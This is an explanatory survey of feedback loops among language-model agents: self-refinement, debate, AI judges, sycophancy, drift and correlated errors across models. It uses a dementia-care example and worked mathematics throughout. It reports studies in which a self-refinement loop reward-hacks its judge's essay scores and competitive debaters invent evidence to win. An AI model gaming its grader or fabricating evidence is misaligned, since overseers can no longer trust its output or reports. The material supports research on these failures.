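# Feedback loops between language-model agents: refinement, drift, sycophancy and shared error

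## How agents give one another feedback in rounds

A language model is a program that reads text and writes what comes next. An agent is a language model that is given a role, instructions and often tools, such as a code editor or a web search, and works over several steps. Agents increasingly work on one another's output. For example, one agent writes a draft, others criticise it, the first revises it, and another approves the result. This is a feedback loop, in which agents' outputs, or judgements of those outputs, become inputs to what the agents write next. Some loops improve the work, but others end with every agent agreeing on a mistake or following a rule more loosely than at the start.

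Suppose a woman's mother has dementia and asks every evening when her husband, who died four years ago, will be home. The daughter asks an AI assistant whether she should keep telling her mother that he is dead. One agent drafts a reply advising her to tell the truth gently every time. A second agent objects that the mother will hear of the death as fresh news each evening, and a third points out that the draft doesn't suggest talking to the mother's doctor or carers. The first agent then writes a new version, which advises the daughter to talk about her father when the question comes, to correct her mother only if she presses, and to ask the carers what they do. The software sends this version to the daughter and saves a copy in a shared record of good replies, where other agents will find it when somebody asks a similar question.

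During that exchange, only the context changed, which is the text a model has before it when it answers. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed unless somebody trains it further. The first draft's context held the daughter's message and the agent's instructions, and the second's also held the first draft and two criticisms. A round is one pass in which agents see earlier outputs or feedback and respond again. All three agents may well run on one model and differ only in their contexts.

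### The main arrangements

Self-critique needs only one model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used it to train a less harmful assistant without asking people to label harmful replies. They gave a model trained only to be helpful prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. When a prompt asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The software then instructed the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply, and the model wrote that the advice invaded the neighbour's privacy. When instructed to rewrite the reply, the model advised against the idea. Each prompt went through four such rounds, each using one of sixteen written principles picked at random. The researchers judged that the first revision removed most of the harm and later ones helped less.

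A few months later Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, turned self-critique into a general recipe. A model M receives a request x and writes a draft y₀. A second prompt asks the same model for specific comments on the draft, f₀, and a third asks for a rewrite. Every earlier draft and comment stays in the prompt, so that each new version is

yₜ₊₁ = M(x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ).

The loop stops after four rounds, or earlier if the comments indicate that nothing is left to fix. With GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, the preference score for replies in a conversation rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, but the share of mathematics problems solved barely rose, from 92.9% to 93.1%. The problem was the feedback. A loop of this kind can only repair faults that its critic detects, and on 94% of the maths problems ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source flagged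 the wrong answers, the gain grew to more than five points.

Splitting the work between a critic and an author may do little to make the feedback independent. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), the same model plays both roles under different instructions. The critic marks a college application essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggests changes, then the author rewrites the essay. They repeat this five times.

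In a debate among equals, agents revise their answers after reading one another's, and none is assigned to be the critic. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) put a question to several copies of ChatGPT separately, then showed each copy the others' answers and asked it for an updated answer, repeating this step over several rounds. One example asks for the total number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent answers 225 and the other answers 595, which is correct. After reading both solutions, the mistaken agent recalculates and gets 560. In the next round it agrees with the other agent on 595. Du and colleagues found their agents rather "agreeable", and prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers. Later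 versions vary which agents read each other's answers. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compare groups in which every agent reads every other, groups with fewer links, and groups in which a central agent collects the answers and writes the update.

"Debate" has an older meaning in AI safety. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a contest in which two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, then a human judge names the winner. Their argument for it depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a game. That argument does not apply to Du's agents, because they have no opponent and gain nothing by exposing a peer's mistake.

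An AI judge is a language model that scores or approves a model's output. In the second stage of Constitutional AI, a judge reads two replies to the same prompt, along with a principle, and picks the less harmful reply. A shared record or forum also exposes an agent's output to readers it never addressed. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave 45 agents identical instructions to look for security flaws in fifteen open-source projects. The agents had a forum for coordinating and were asked to review one another's findings. A separate arbiter agent then ruled on whether each reported flaw was new and valid. This system combined peer review, a judge and a shared record, which is typical of current practice.

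By 2026 such systems were part of ordinary software work. Anthropic added agent teams to Claude Code, its tool for programmers, in February. Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* (2026) describes a lead agent that hands parts of a job to teammates working in parallel. OpenAI offers a similar feature, according to *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) by the testing company Vals AI. In Vals AI's trial on a coding benchmark, teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and the difference in score was statistically significant in one of four comparisons.

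Claude writes and reviews about 90% of Claude Code's code, according to Osmani (2026) in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*. The developer paddo (2026) describes the review steps in *Claude Reviewing Claude*. One agent reads the change in a fresh context, several look for bugs in parallel, others vote on each reported bug, and the system posts only the findings that survive. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Wang (2026) writes in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the team aims for the "minimum amount of human review time" that does not raise the number of reversed changes or incidents.

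Other loops involve larger groups of agents, or agents acting for different people. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports on 1,000 agents that shared a database and reproduced a formal, computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, point to products in which several users' agents add to one group food order or work in one team channel. In the proof project, a proof checker rejects a faulty step however many agents approve of it. In a closed loop, which receives no new correction from tests, people or the outside world, the agents' opinion of the work is the only check on it.

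### Where feedback leaves a trace

Feedback can persist in the current context, in a stored memory or in the model's weights. Feedback in the context lasts as long as the session, but it can still do harm in that time. In Pan and colleagues' essay experiment, a GPT-3.5 judge's scores rose over five rounds while human readers' scores stalled and then fell, even though the weights never changed. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task as intended.

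A stored memory is a file, database or forum that outlives the session. It affects later agents only when software retrieves some of it into their context. The reply to the daughter could sit unread for months, or a hundred agents could read it in a day. If it contains bad advice, an administrator can delete it, but that doesn't correct replies that agents have already modelled on it.

Changing the weights takes a deliberate training step. Bai and colleagues trained a fresh model on the revised replies, then used the AI judge's choices to build a scoring model and trained the assistant further to earn high scores from it. The assistant then refused to help with the wifi even with no critique in its context. Du and colleagues suggested that debates could also supply training data, creating a "self-improvement loop". Training spreads a lesson to every agent that runs on the new weights, including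 agents doing unrelated work, and a wrong lesson can't be removed by deleting a single entry. The same text can also pass through all three places. The daughter's reply began in a context, went into a record, and might end up in a training set a year later.

### Four ways to go wrong together

Inter-agent sycophancy occurs when an agent agrees with a peer more than the peer's evidence or argument warrants. For example, an agent with the right answer might switch after a peer writes "I'm confident it's the other one". In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) define sycophancy by the agent's role. A debater should hold an accurate position under disagreement, and a judge should assess substance, so a judge that favours a polished but mistaken answer is also sycophantic.

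An agent conforms when it becomes more likely to take a position because more of its peers hold it, whatever the reason. For example, it might keep its answer when one peer objects but drop it when five do. Conforming can be reasonable, because five peers who worked separately provide better evidence than one, as long as they don't all make the same mistakes.

Agents often make the same mistake without influencing one another, usually because they share training or design. This is called shared error. Anthropic gives a harmless example in which 30 agents built on one model started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic classes this as "conformity", but the agents started simultaneously, so they had no earlier choice to copy. Agents built on the same model can share a bug or a moral blind spot in the same way,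 so objections from five of them may be little more informative than an objection from one.

Drift is a cumulative change in behaviour over rounds, away from the starting standard or task. For example, the saved reply might warn the daughter never to lie about her mother's medication. One agent shortens the warning, another moves it to the end, a third calls it optional, and a later one cuts it for length. Each edit is small enough to pass a reviewer who compares the new version only with the previous one.

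Suppose three agents end a debate by all telling the daughter to say, every evening, that her husband is on his way, and that this is bad advice. The last round would look the same whether the cause was shared error, conformity or sycophancy. The answers the agents gave before reading one another help narrow down the cause. If all three began with the bad advice, they shared an error and the debate failed to catch it. If one began with different advice and switched, its peers influenced it, perhaps because their argument was good. An experimenter can then test for conformity by varying the number of peers while keeping the arguments the same, or test for sycophancy by keeping the number the same and replacing a sound argument with an empty one. An agent that yields just as readily to the empty argument is sycophantic, and it may well fail the conformity test too.

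Yao and colleagues measure the outcome of a debate and its cause separately. Their "disagreement collapse rate" is the share of debates that start with disagreement and at least one correct agent but do not end with everyone correct. The rate includes debates that end in deadlock as well as those where correct agents give in, so it cannot show sycophancy by itself. To detect sycophancy, they ask another model, GPT-5-mini, whether each agent reasoned independently or echoed its peers, so this second measure depends on how accurately GPT-5-mini judges this.

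Agents can also agree because of how evidence is distributed among them. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice in which the facts they all held favoured the wrong option, while the facts that would have settled it were each held by only one agent. Groups running on Mythos 5, the best model in the test, chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on other models did so 17 to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. An agent in such a group may have given in to the others or never mentioned what it knew.

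### What a fair test compares

Comparing a debate with a single agent's first answer overstates the benefit of discussion, because a debate also adds agents, attempts and time. One necessary comparison is with a majority vote, which takes the most common answer among agents that have not seen one another's answers. In experiments by Du and colleagues, a lone agent solved 77% of grade-school maths problems, a vote among three agents solved 81%, and a three-agent debate solved 85%. Half of the gain therefore needed no discussion, and the other half is doubtful because each figure has a margin of error of about four points. Discussion clearly helped on arithmetic, where debate scored 82% and the vote 69%, although three agents debating over two rounds write at least six answers and the vote used three. Choi and colleagues found that voting accounts for most of debate's gain across later tests.

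The other comparison is isolated self-correction, in which an agent revises its answer over several rounds without seeing any peer. This revision can itself change the agent's scores. When Du and colleagues had a lone agent reflect on its answer, its arithmetic score rose from 67% to 72%, while its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, fell from 64% to 58%. Neither change is much larger than its margin of error, but without this comparison, either could be mistaken for the influence of peers.

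In paddo's software development logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. This is consistent with Claude's reviewers sharing blind spots. But here too, Claude did not review the same changes again, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from using a different model and how much came from an additional review.

Both comparisons are easy to run when answers are easy to match. One of Du's arithmetic problems, 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27, has one correct answer, 246. Normative behaviour, meaning behaviour judged against a rule, value or ethical standard, is harder to match. Two good replies to the daughter may not share a sentence, so somebody has to sort the replies into a few bins, such as "correct her" and "do not correct her", before counting the most common answer. That sorting loses much of what makes a reply considerate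 or careless.

The scores people give can depend on the instructions they receive. In earlier work, Anthropic had told its raters to pick the more harmless of two replies. For Constitutional AI, it told them to prefer, between equally harmless replies, the one that engaged with the question instead of dodging it. The measured gap in harmlessness between a model trained only to be helpful and one trained to be both helpful and harmless was then much smaller than before. Bai and colleagues attributed this to the new instructions, though they had also changed their supplier of raters. Whether the rounds of revision improved the replies also depends on how much weight each score gets, because harmlessness scores rose over the rounds while helpfulness scores fell.

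Human preferences are a noisy target. Choi and colleagues included a task that scores agents on whether they match people's recorded preferences between replies. Two small models scored between 44% and 54% in every arrangement tried, from a single agent to five rounds of debate, while one of them reached 99% on arithmetic by voting. Experimenters can avoid some of this noise by choosing a rule whose violations anyone can verify, as in tests of whether cheating spreads from agent to agent. Such tests give unambiguous counts, but they cover few of the cases where thoughtful people would give different advice, as with the daughter's question.

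## What mathematical models predict about repeated rounds

Choi and colleagues use a mathematical model of debate to explain why voting works well. In the model, discussion changes agents' answers but not their average chance of being right. The model is simple enough to solve by hand, and later researchers have modified it to find out what would make discussion help or harm.

### Beliefs as counts

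An agent in this model faces a question with a fixed list of possible answers and holds a count for each one. If the counts are 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one, the agent answers correctly with probability 0.6. It first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which centres on 0.6 and 0.4 and is narrower when the counts are larger. It then draws an answer using those probabilities. This randomness represents how a language model can give different answers to the same question.

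In each round, the agent reads its own latest answer and those of its neighbours, and adds one to an answer's count each time that answer appears. The count doesn't depend on the reasoning behind an answer, so a carefully argued answer adds as much as a lucky guess.

Let a be the agent's count on the right answer and S its total count, so that its belief in the right answer is p = a/S. It now reads n answers. If the agents that wrote them are also right with probability p on average, it should expect np of those answers to be right. Its expected new belief is

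(a + np) / (S + n) = (Sp + np) / (S + n) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game is the usual example. It goes up and down, but playing longer brings no expected profit.

The agent's belief becomes harder to change as answers accumulate. If it reads five answers a round, its total grows from 10 to 15 to 20, so each new answer shifts its belief less. Chance answers in early rounds therefore have a lasting effect, but the agent is no more accurate on average. The same is true of an agent that rereads only its own answers, so in this model isolated self-correction also neither helps nor hurts accuracy on average.

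### Five agents choose a reply

Suppose the daughter's question has two possible replies, to correct her mother every time or only if she presses, and five agents must choose between them. Take the second as right, and give each agent counts of 6 for it and 4 against. A vote before any discussion is right if at least three agents choose the second reply, which has probability

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ = 0.683.

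Now all five agents read the same five answers. If c of those answers were right, each agent's belief becomes (6 + c)/15. On average c is 3, so the average belief is still 0.6, but the agents' beliefs now move together. They all drop to 0.47 if only one of the first answers was right, and rise to 0.67 if four were. Averaged over the possible values of c, a second vote is right with probability 0.675.

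Voting works because independent mistakes partly cancel out. With 101 independent agents of this kind, a vote would be right about 98% of the time. When agents have read the same answers, their mistakes are less independent, so voting helps less. The loss is larger when agents change their first views more easily. Counts of 0.6 and 0.4 give the same starting belief as 6 and 4, but one round of discussion then cuts the vote's chance of being right to 0.646. If the agents start out mostly wrong, discussion can slightly improve the vote. With counts of 4 and 6, its chance of being right rises from 0.317 to 0.325, because shared luck sometimes moves the whole group toward the right answer.

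The model also applies to questions that aren't factual. Someone outside the group has to decide which reply is right, but the agents would update in the same way whichever reply that person chose. An agent also moves towards a majority only in proportion to the majority's size, whereas in magnet-like models of conformity a small lead can move a whole population to one reply.

### The test against voting

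Choi and colleagues compared voting with debate on seven benchmarks, using groups of five agents built on Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1-8B, two small open models. The table gives the percentage of questions that a group vote got right before discussion and after two or five rounds in which every agent reads every other agent's output.

| Benchmark | Qwen: vote | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | Llama: vote | 2 rounds | 5 rounds |
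|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 85.0 |
| Grade-school maths | 94.0 | 88.7 | 83.3 | 87.3 | 79.3 | 78.0 |
| Professional medicine | 79.4 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 78.7 | 74.6 |
| Formal logic | 54.0 | 55.6 | 47.6 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 50.0 |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 80.3 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 69.3 | 67.7 | 63.0 |
| Common sense | 83.0 | 85.7 | 84.3 | 78.0 | 72.7 | 70.0 |
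| Human preferences (HH-RLHF) | 48.7 | 49.7 | 50.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 | 52.7 |
| Average | 76.9 | 73.8 | 70.5 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 67.6 |

Voting before discussion gave the best average for both models. After five rounds, the Qwen agents did slightly worse than a single Qwen agent, which averaged 72.1%. The pattern was similar with three GPT-4 agents on four of the benchmarks, where no score changed by more than two points over three rounds.

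HH-RLHF, the test of human preferences, is the only benchmark on which debate stayed ahead of the vote for both small models at both lengths. But the lead was one to three points on 300 pairs, well within the margin of error, and the agents scored about 50% on a choice between two replies, which is no better than chance. The result therefore provides very little evidence about whether discussion improves judgements of value.

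A vote can become less accurate even when the individual voters don't, so Choi and colleagues also tracked the five agents' average accuracy, which their theory predicts will stay level. On professional medicine, Qwen's average was 80.2% in both the first and the fifth round. On formal logic it fell in every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%, so debate seems to have made the agents less accurate. The series also starts at round 1, which in the paper's notation comes after agents have read one another's first answers. Lone Qwen agents averaged 81% on arithmetic, but the debaters averaged only 54% in round 1. If the series follows that notation, the largest change came before it began. The theory explains why debate often fails to help, but not why accuracy fell this much.

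Some of debate's earlier success may come from how software extracted the answers. Choi and colleagues scored Qwen on grade-school maths using Du and colleagues' extraction method, and debate beat the vote by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they made every agent state its final answer in a fixed format, the vote won by 94.0% to 88.7%.

### What moves beliefs up or down

The derivation assumes that an agent's peers are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. This holds when identical agents all read one another, but fails when one agent is more likely to be right than the rest. Suppose one agent has counts of 9 and 1 and the other four have 5 and 5. After a round, the first agent's expected belief falls from 0.90 to 0.79, while the others' rises from 0.50 to 0.53. The group's average stays at 0.58 because the others' combined gain equals the first agent's loss.

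Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) found a similar result when they paired different models to look for mistakes in GPT-4's answers (*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*). Pairs that sought consensus scored near the average of their two members, because the stronger agent gave up correct judgements to agree.

The derivation also gives every answer the same weight. If each right answer counted double, perhaps because right answers tend to come with better arguments, the average belief in the example with counts of 6 and 4 would rise in one round from 0.60 to 0.66, and a vote would then be right 77% of the time. If each wrong answer counted double instead, because it sounded more convincing, the same procedure would lower the average belief to 0.54 and the vote's accuracy to 56%.

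To test the case where accuracy rises over rounds, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to lock in any right answer as soon as an agent gave it. After five rounds, the Qwen agents averaged 83%, compared with about 71% in ordinary debate. No real system can do this without knowing the answers, and even random guessing would improve under this rule, because right guesses stay and wrong ones get another try. Choi and colleagues also tried two rules that need no answer key. Under one, agents that matched the majority kept their answers, and under the other, each agent copied the majority 30% of the time. After five rounds, these rules averaged about 75% and 76%, which beat ordinary debate, but neither beat the plain vote, at 76.9%.

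An agent can also check the question for itself. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add such a check to the model and call it private critique. After reading its peers, the agent adds m counts of its own. Let δ be the number of those counts that it expects to place on the right answer, minus mp, the number it would place there if it merely repeated its current belief. With each peer's answer still adding one count, the expected new belief is

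p + δ / (S + m + n).

Belief in the right answer therefore rises only if the check is more accurate than the agent's existing belief. For example, suppose a check is worth five counts and puts 70% of its weight on the right answer. It raises the belief of an agent with counts of 6 and 4 from 0.60 to 0.625, but lowers that of an agent with counts of 8 and 2 from 0.80 to 0.775. The same reviewer can therefore help a weak author but harm a strong one. In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive the same condition for evidence that a group weighs before giving its final answer.

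Even a good check brings smaller gains each round, because the total count in the denominator keeps growing. If δ stayed at 0.5 in this example, the first three rounds would add 0.025, 0.017 and 0.013. The agents also read increasingly similar text, so their answers become more correlated. In Liu and colleagues' bound on a vote's error, N votes with correlation ρ count as only N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes, so five votes with a correlation of 0.5 count as fewer than two. Because of shared error, the answers may be correlated even before the first round. The shrinking gains and rising correlation would make accuracy climb for a few rounds and then fall, a pattern Liu and colleagues observed on three of their four mathematics benchmarks.

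Chen and colleagues show that debaters who gain only by convincing a judge may settle into sending messages that carry no information about the truth. An ideal judge would ignore such messages and do no worse than without a debate, but real judges are easier to fool. On four of six pairs of models, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better single agent on a measure that mainly rewards catching errors. The transcripts contained invented evidence and overconfident claims.

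Chen and colleagues also prove that collaborative debate, which aims to share information, does at least as well as competitive debate. But they compare the best stable outcome of collaboration with the worst stable outcome of competition, so some of collaboration's advantage comes from how they define the comparison. Their proof that uninformative messages cannot help an ideal judge is more secure. An information-theoretic argument about closed loops that retrain agents on their own output has a similar basis.

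### How one good argument can beat a majority

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, prove that debate can beat the initial majority vote. This result is compatible with that of Choi and colleagues because the agents in the two models learn from one another in different ways.

In Hu and colleagues' model, an agent uses its peers' responses to work out which underlying "concept", or way of understanding the question, is correct. Its belief in a concept is proportional to

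prior belief × P(question | concept) × P(response 1 | concept) × … × P(response n | concept).

For example, the mother's nightly question could be a request for information or an expression of anxiety that calls for comfort. Suppose comfort is the right reading and an agent starts out undecided. One peer points out that the mother hears of the death as if for the first time every evening, a response 20 times as likely from someone who reads the question as a need for comfort. Four others just advise telling the truth, and each of their responses is 1.5 times as likely from someone who reads it as a request for information. The odds in favour of comfort are then 20 to 1.5⁴, or about 4 to 1, so the agent's belief in that reading rises to 0.80. If the agent only counted answers, starting with a count of 5 for each reading, one answer for comfort and four against would lower its belief to 0.40.

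Hu and colleagues' theorem assumes that at least one initial response fits the correct concept better than any other. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, use this assumption to reconcile the two results. Discussion is neutral when agents are alike and only mix their answers, but it can correct those answers when an agent gives a response that is strong evidence for the right one. Having a right answer among the responses makes little difference by itself. In the worked example with counts of 6 and 4, knowing that at least one of the first five answers is right raises the expected belief only from 0.600 to 0.602. In Hu and colleagues' model, whether discussion corrects the agents depends on their recognising that a sound response is strong evidence.

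The result also depends on the wrong responses being weak evidence. If each of the four wrong responses in the example were three times as likely under the wrong reading, the odds would be 81 to 20 against comfort. The assumptions Hu and colleagues list do not rule this out, so the theorem is worded more broadly than the formula supports. They also assume that responses are independent once the concept is fixed, and they acknowledge that this may fail if agents copy one another or share strong biases. After the first round of a debate, every agent has read the others' responses, so multiplying the likelihoods of those responses can count one argument several times.

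Yoa and colleagues conclude that agents should start a discussion only when it has a good chance of helping. In their system, a leader answers alone and consults a peer only if the probabilities of the words in its answer indicate doubt. Their guarantee that this improves accuracy assumes that peers often have the right answer when the leader is unsure, that the leader benefits from reading it, and that unhelpful peers do no harm on average. For example, if the leader is unsure on 30% of questions, a peer has the right answer on half of those, and reading it raises the leader's accuracy on them by 20 percentage points, the guaranteed overall gain is three percentage points.

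### Confidence, variety and training

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have each agent state its confidence from 0 to 10, and their model gives more weight to answers stated with more confidence. They prove that the expected belief in the right answer then rises instead of staying level, provided that more confident answers are more often right. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the weighting does not raise this belief, and if wrong answers are stated more confidently, it lowers it. Language models often state high confidence when they are wrong, so the researchers trained their agents to report confidence accurately and to use the confidence other agents report.

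They also made the first answers more varied. A pool of agents produced ten answers, and the software picked five with as many different conclusions as possible. This changes where a debate starts but leaves the updates neutral. The table gives each method's plain average, in per cent, over the eight test scores that Zhu and colleagues report.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
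| Vote before discussion | 72.6 | 68.1 |
| Ordinary debate | 69.1 | 66.5 |
| Debate with varied first answers | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| Debate with stated confidence | 74.2 | 70.3 |
| Debate with both | 75.1 | 70.6 |

Using both methods beat the vote by about two and a half points. The reward for accurate confidence seems to matter, because agents trained only to pick the best answer, again with varied first answers, averaged 73.1% and 69.3%. Variety raised the chance that at least one first answer was right from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama, but accuracy rose surprisingly little, to only about one point above the vote. The agents often failed to choose the right answer even when one of them had started with it.

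Liu and colleagues trained models to choose between conflicting answers. During training, a model solves a problem several times, reads two of its own solutions, which usually have different answers, and earns a reward if its next answer is correct. They tested groups of five agents on four sets of mathematics problems. With ordinary training, the largest model, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.6 points below its initial vote after one round of debate. With debate training, it scored 61.6% after debate, 4.9 points above its initial vote. Two smaller models gained 3.5 and 1.7 points. However, a debate uses twice as many answers as the initial vote. When the debate-trained Qwen3-8B voted without discussion, using 32 answers per problem on three of the sets and four on the other, it averaged 65.0%.

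Zhao and colleagues distinguish between whether any agent has the right answer and whether the group chooses it. Debate gains accuracy over an initial vote when it recovers right answers that the majority missed or finds new ones, and it loses accuracy when it overturns a correct majority. In one of their tests, four slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B answered 300 exam questions. The initial vote was right on 72.3% of them, and at least one agent was right on 84.0%, so discussion could have gained up to 11.7 points from the answers already present, but it gained four. By the fifth round, at least one agent still had the right answer on only 76.3% of questions, so further discussion had little left to recover.

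They also tested whether agents respond to reasons or only to repetition. They showed agents correct and incorrect arguments of equal length, with every stated answer removed. The correct arguments moved agents further towards the right answer in all four combinations of model and benchmark. This is evidence against counting every answer equally, at least for these models and questions.

One test set contains 60 moral questions with an answer key. A vote among 20 answers from Qwen3-4B scored 30%, and ordinary debate scored 50%. But a vote among altered copies of the model, chosen for their accuracy on training questions, scored 70% without discussion, and the best debating group reached 73%. With OLMo-3-7B, another open model, the vote scored 25% and ordinary debate 23%. Differences of a few points mean little with so few questions, but more varied voters gave Qwen a large gain without any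 debate.

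## Measurements of the mistakes that models share

Voting works better when the models vary, because their mistakes partly cancel out. To measure how varied today's models are, researchers ask many models the same questions separately and compare their mistakes. No model sees another's answers, so the mistakes they share can't come from sycophancy or conformity.

### Three measures of overlap

The simplest measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. If a question has three wrong options, two models picking among them at random would match a third of the time. The measure shows how similar the models' joint mistakes are, but not how often both get a question wrong.

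A correlation of errors measures how often they fail together. Score each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If two models are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the chance that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two models that each fail on 30% of questions would both fail on 9% if their errors were independent. If the correlation between their errors were 0.391, they would both fail on about 17%.

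The effective number of votes converts this correlation into a panel size. If one model's error has variance σ², the average error of k models has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k, while the average of n independent models has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

which is the formula in Liu and colleagues' bound on a vote's error. However many models join, n_eff never exceeds 1/r.

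### Nine judges worth about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one most often chosen by 100 people. The judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and their errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, so

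n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18.

Five judges were already worth 1.96 votes, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be 0.04, which is the product of the nine error rates multiplied by 1,000. On 29 of the 51 pairs, all nine judges gave the same wrong label. Those 29 were about 9% of the panel's unanimous verdicts.

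Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets and on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two replies.

| Task | Mean correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
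| Choosing a reply (RewardBench) | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Asking the judges to reason step by step on the first task slightly raised the correlation, to 0.456, and slightly lowered the number of effective votes, to 1.94.

The effective number of votes (n_eff) is based on pairs of models, so it can miss what happens in a larger group. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of question. All three models on a panel fail on one kind, and a different model fails alone on each of the others. Each model is then wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, so their correlation is zero and n_eff is 3. Three independent models with the same error rate would also have an n_eff of 3, but they would all fail together on 12.5% of questions instead of 25%, and their majority vote would be right on 50% instead of 75%.

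Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, directly measures how often all models fail on the same question. If all of them are wrong on a share β of questions, no method that picks one of their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. All 67 models tested were wrong on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%.

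Chen also found that when 79 graduate-level science questions came with multiple-choice options, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without the options, every model failed on ten of them. This matters for agents that write free text, because at least one model in a large group will usually guess the right option, so multiple-choice tests can hide questions that no model can answer.

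Correlation also limits what clever ways of combining answers can achieve. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, assume that each model errs when a hidden score falls below a threshold, and that the scores of any two models have correlation ρ. If each model is right with probability α, then even the best possible rule, with unlimited models, has an error rate of

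Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With models that are right 80% of the time and a ρ of 0.5, the error rate never falls below 12%.

### Hundreds of models, Colombian law and rough estimates

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest measurements. It covers 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on HELM, Stanford's leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had chosen at random among the wrong options, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time.

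Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find which pairs of models agreed most on their errors. On the Hugging Face data, having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate, and having the same base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, having the same developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered much more there, and more accurate models made more similar errors. Two models of average accuracy from different developers gave the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both missed. According to the regression, the figure would be about 74% for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate.

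*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, and a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The researchers attribute the vote's poor result to correlated errors, but weak voters must also have contributed, because the 15 models averaged only about 75% accuracy. The vote still beat 11 of them, and a user without an answer key wouldn't know which model to trust instead. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions, so the figure is little support for the researchers' conclusion that the group "knows" the answer.

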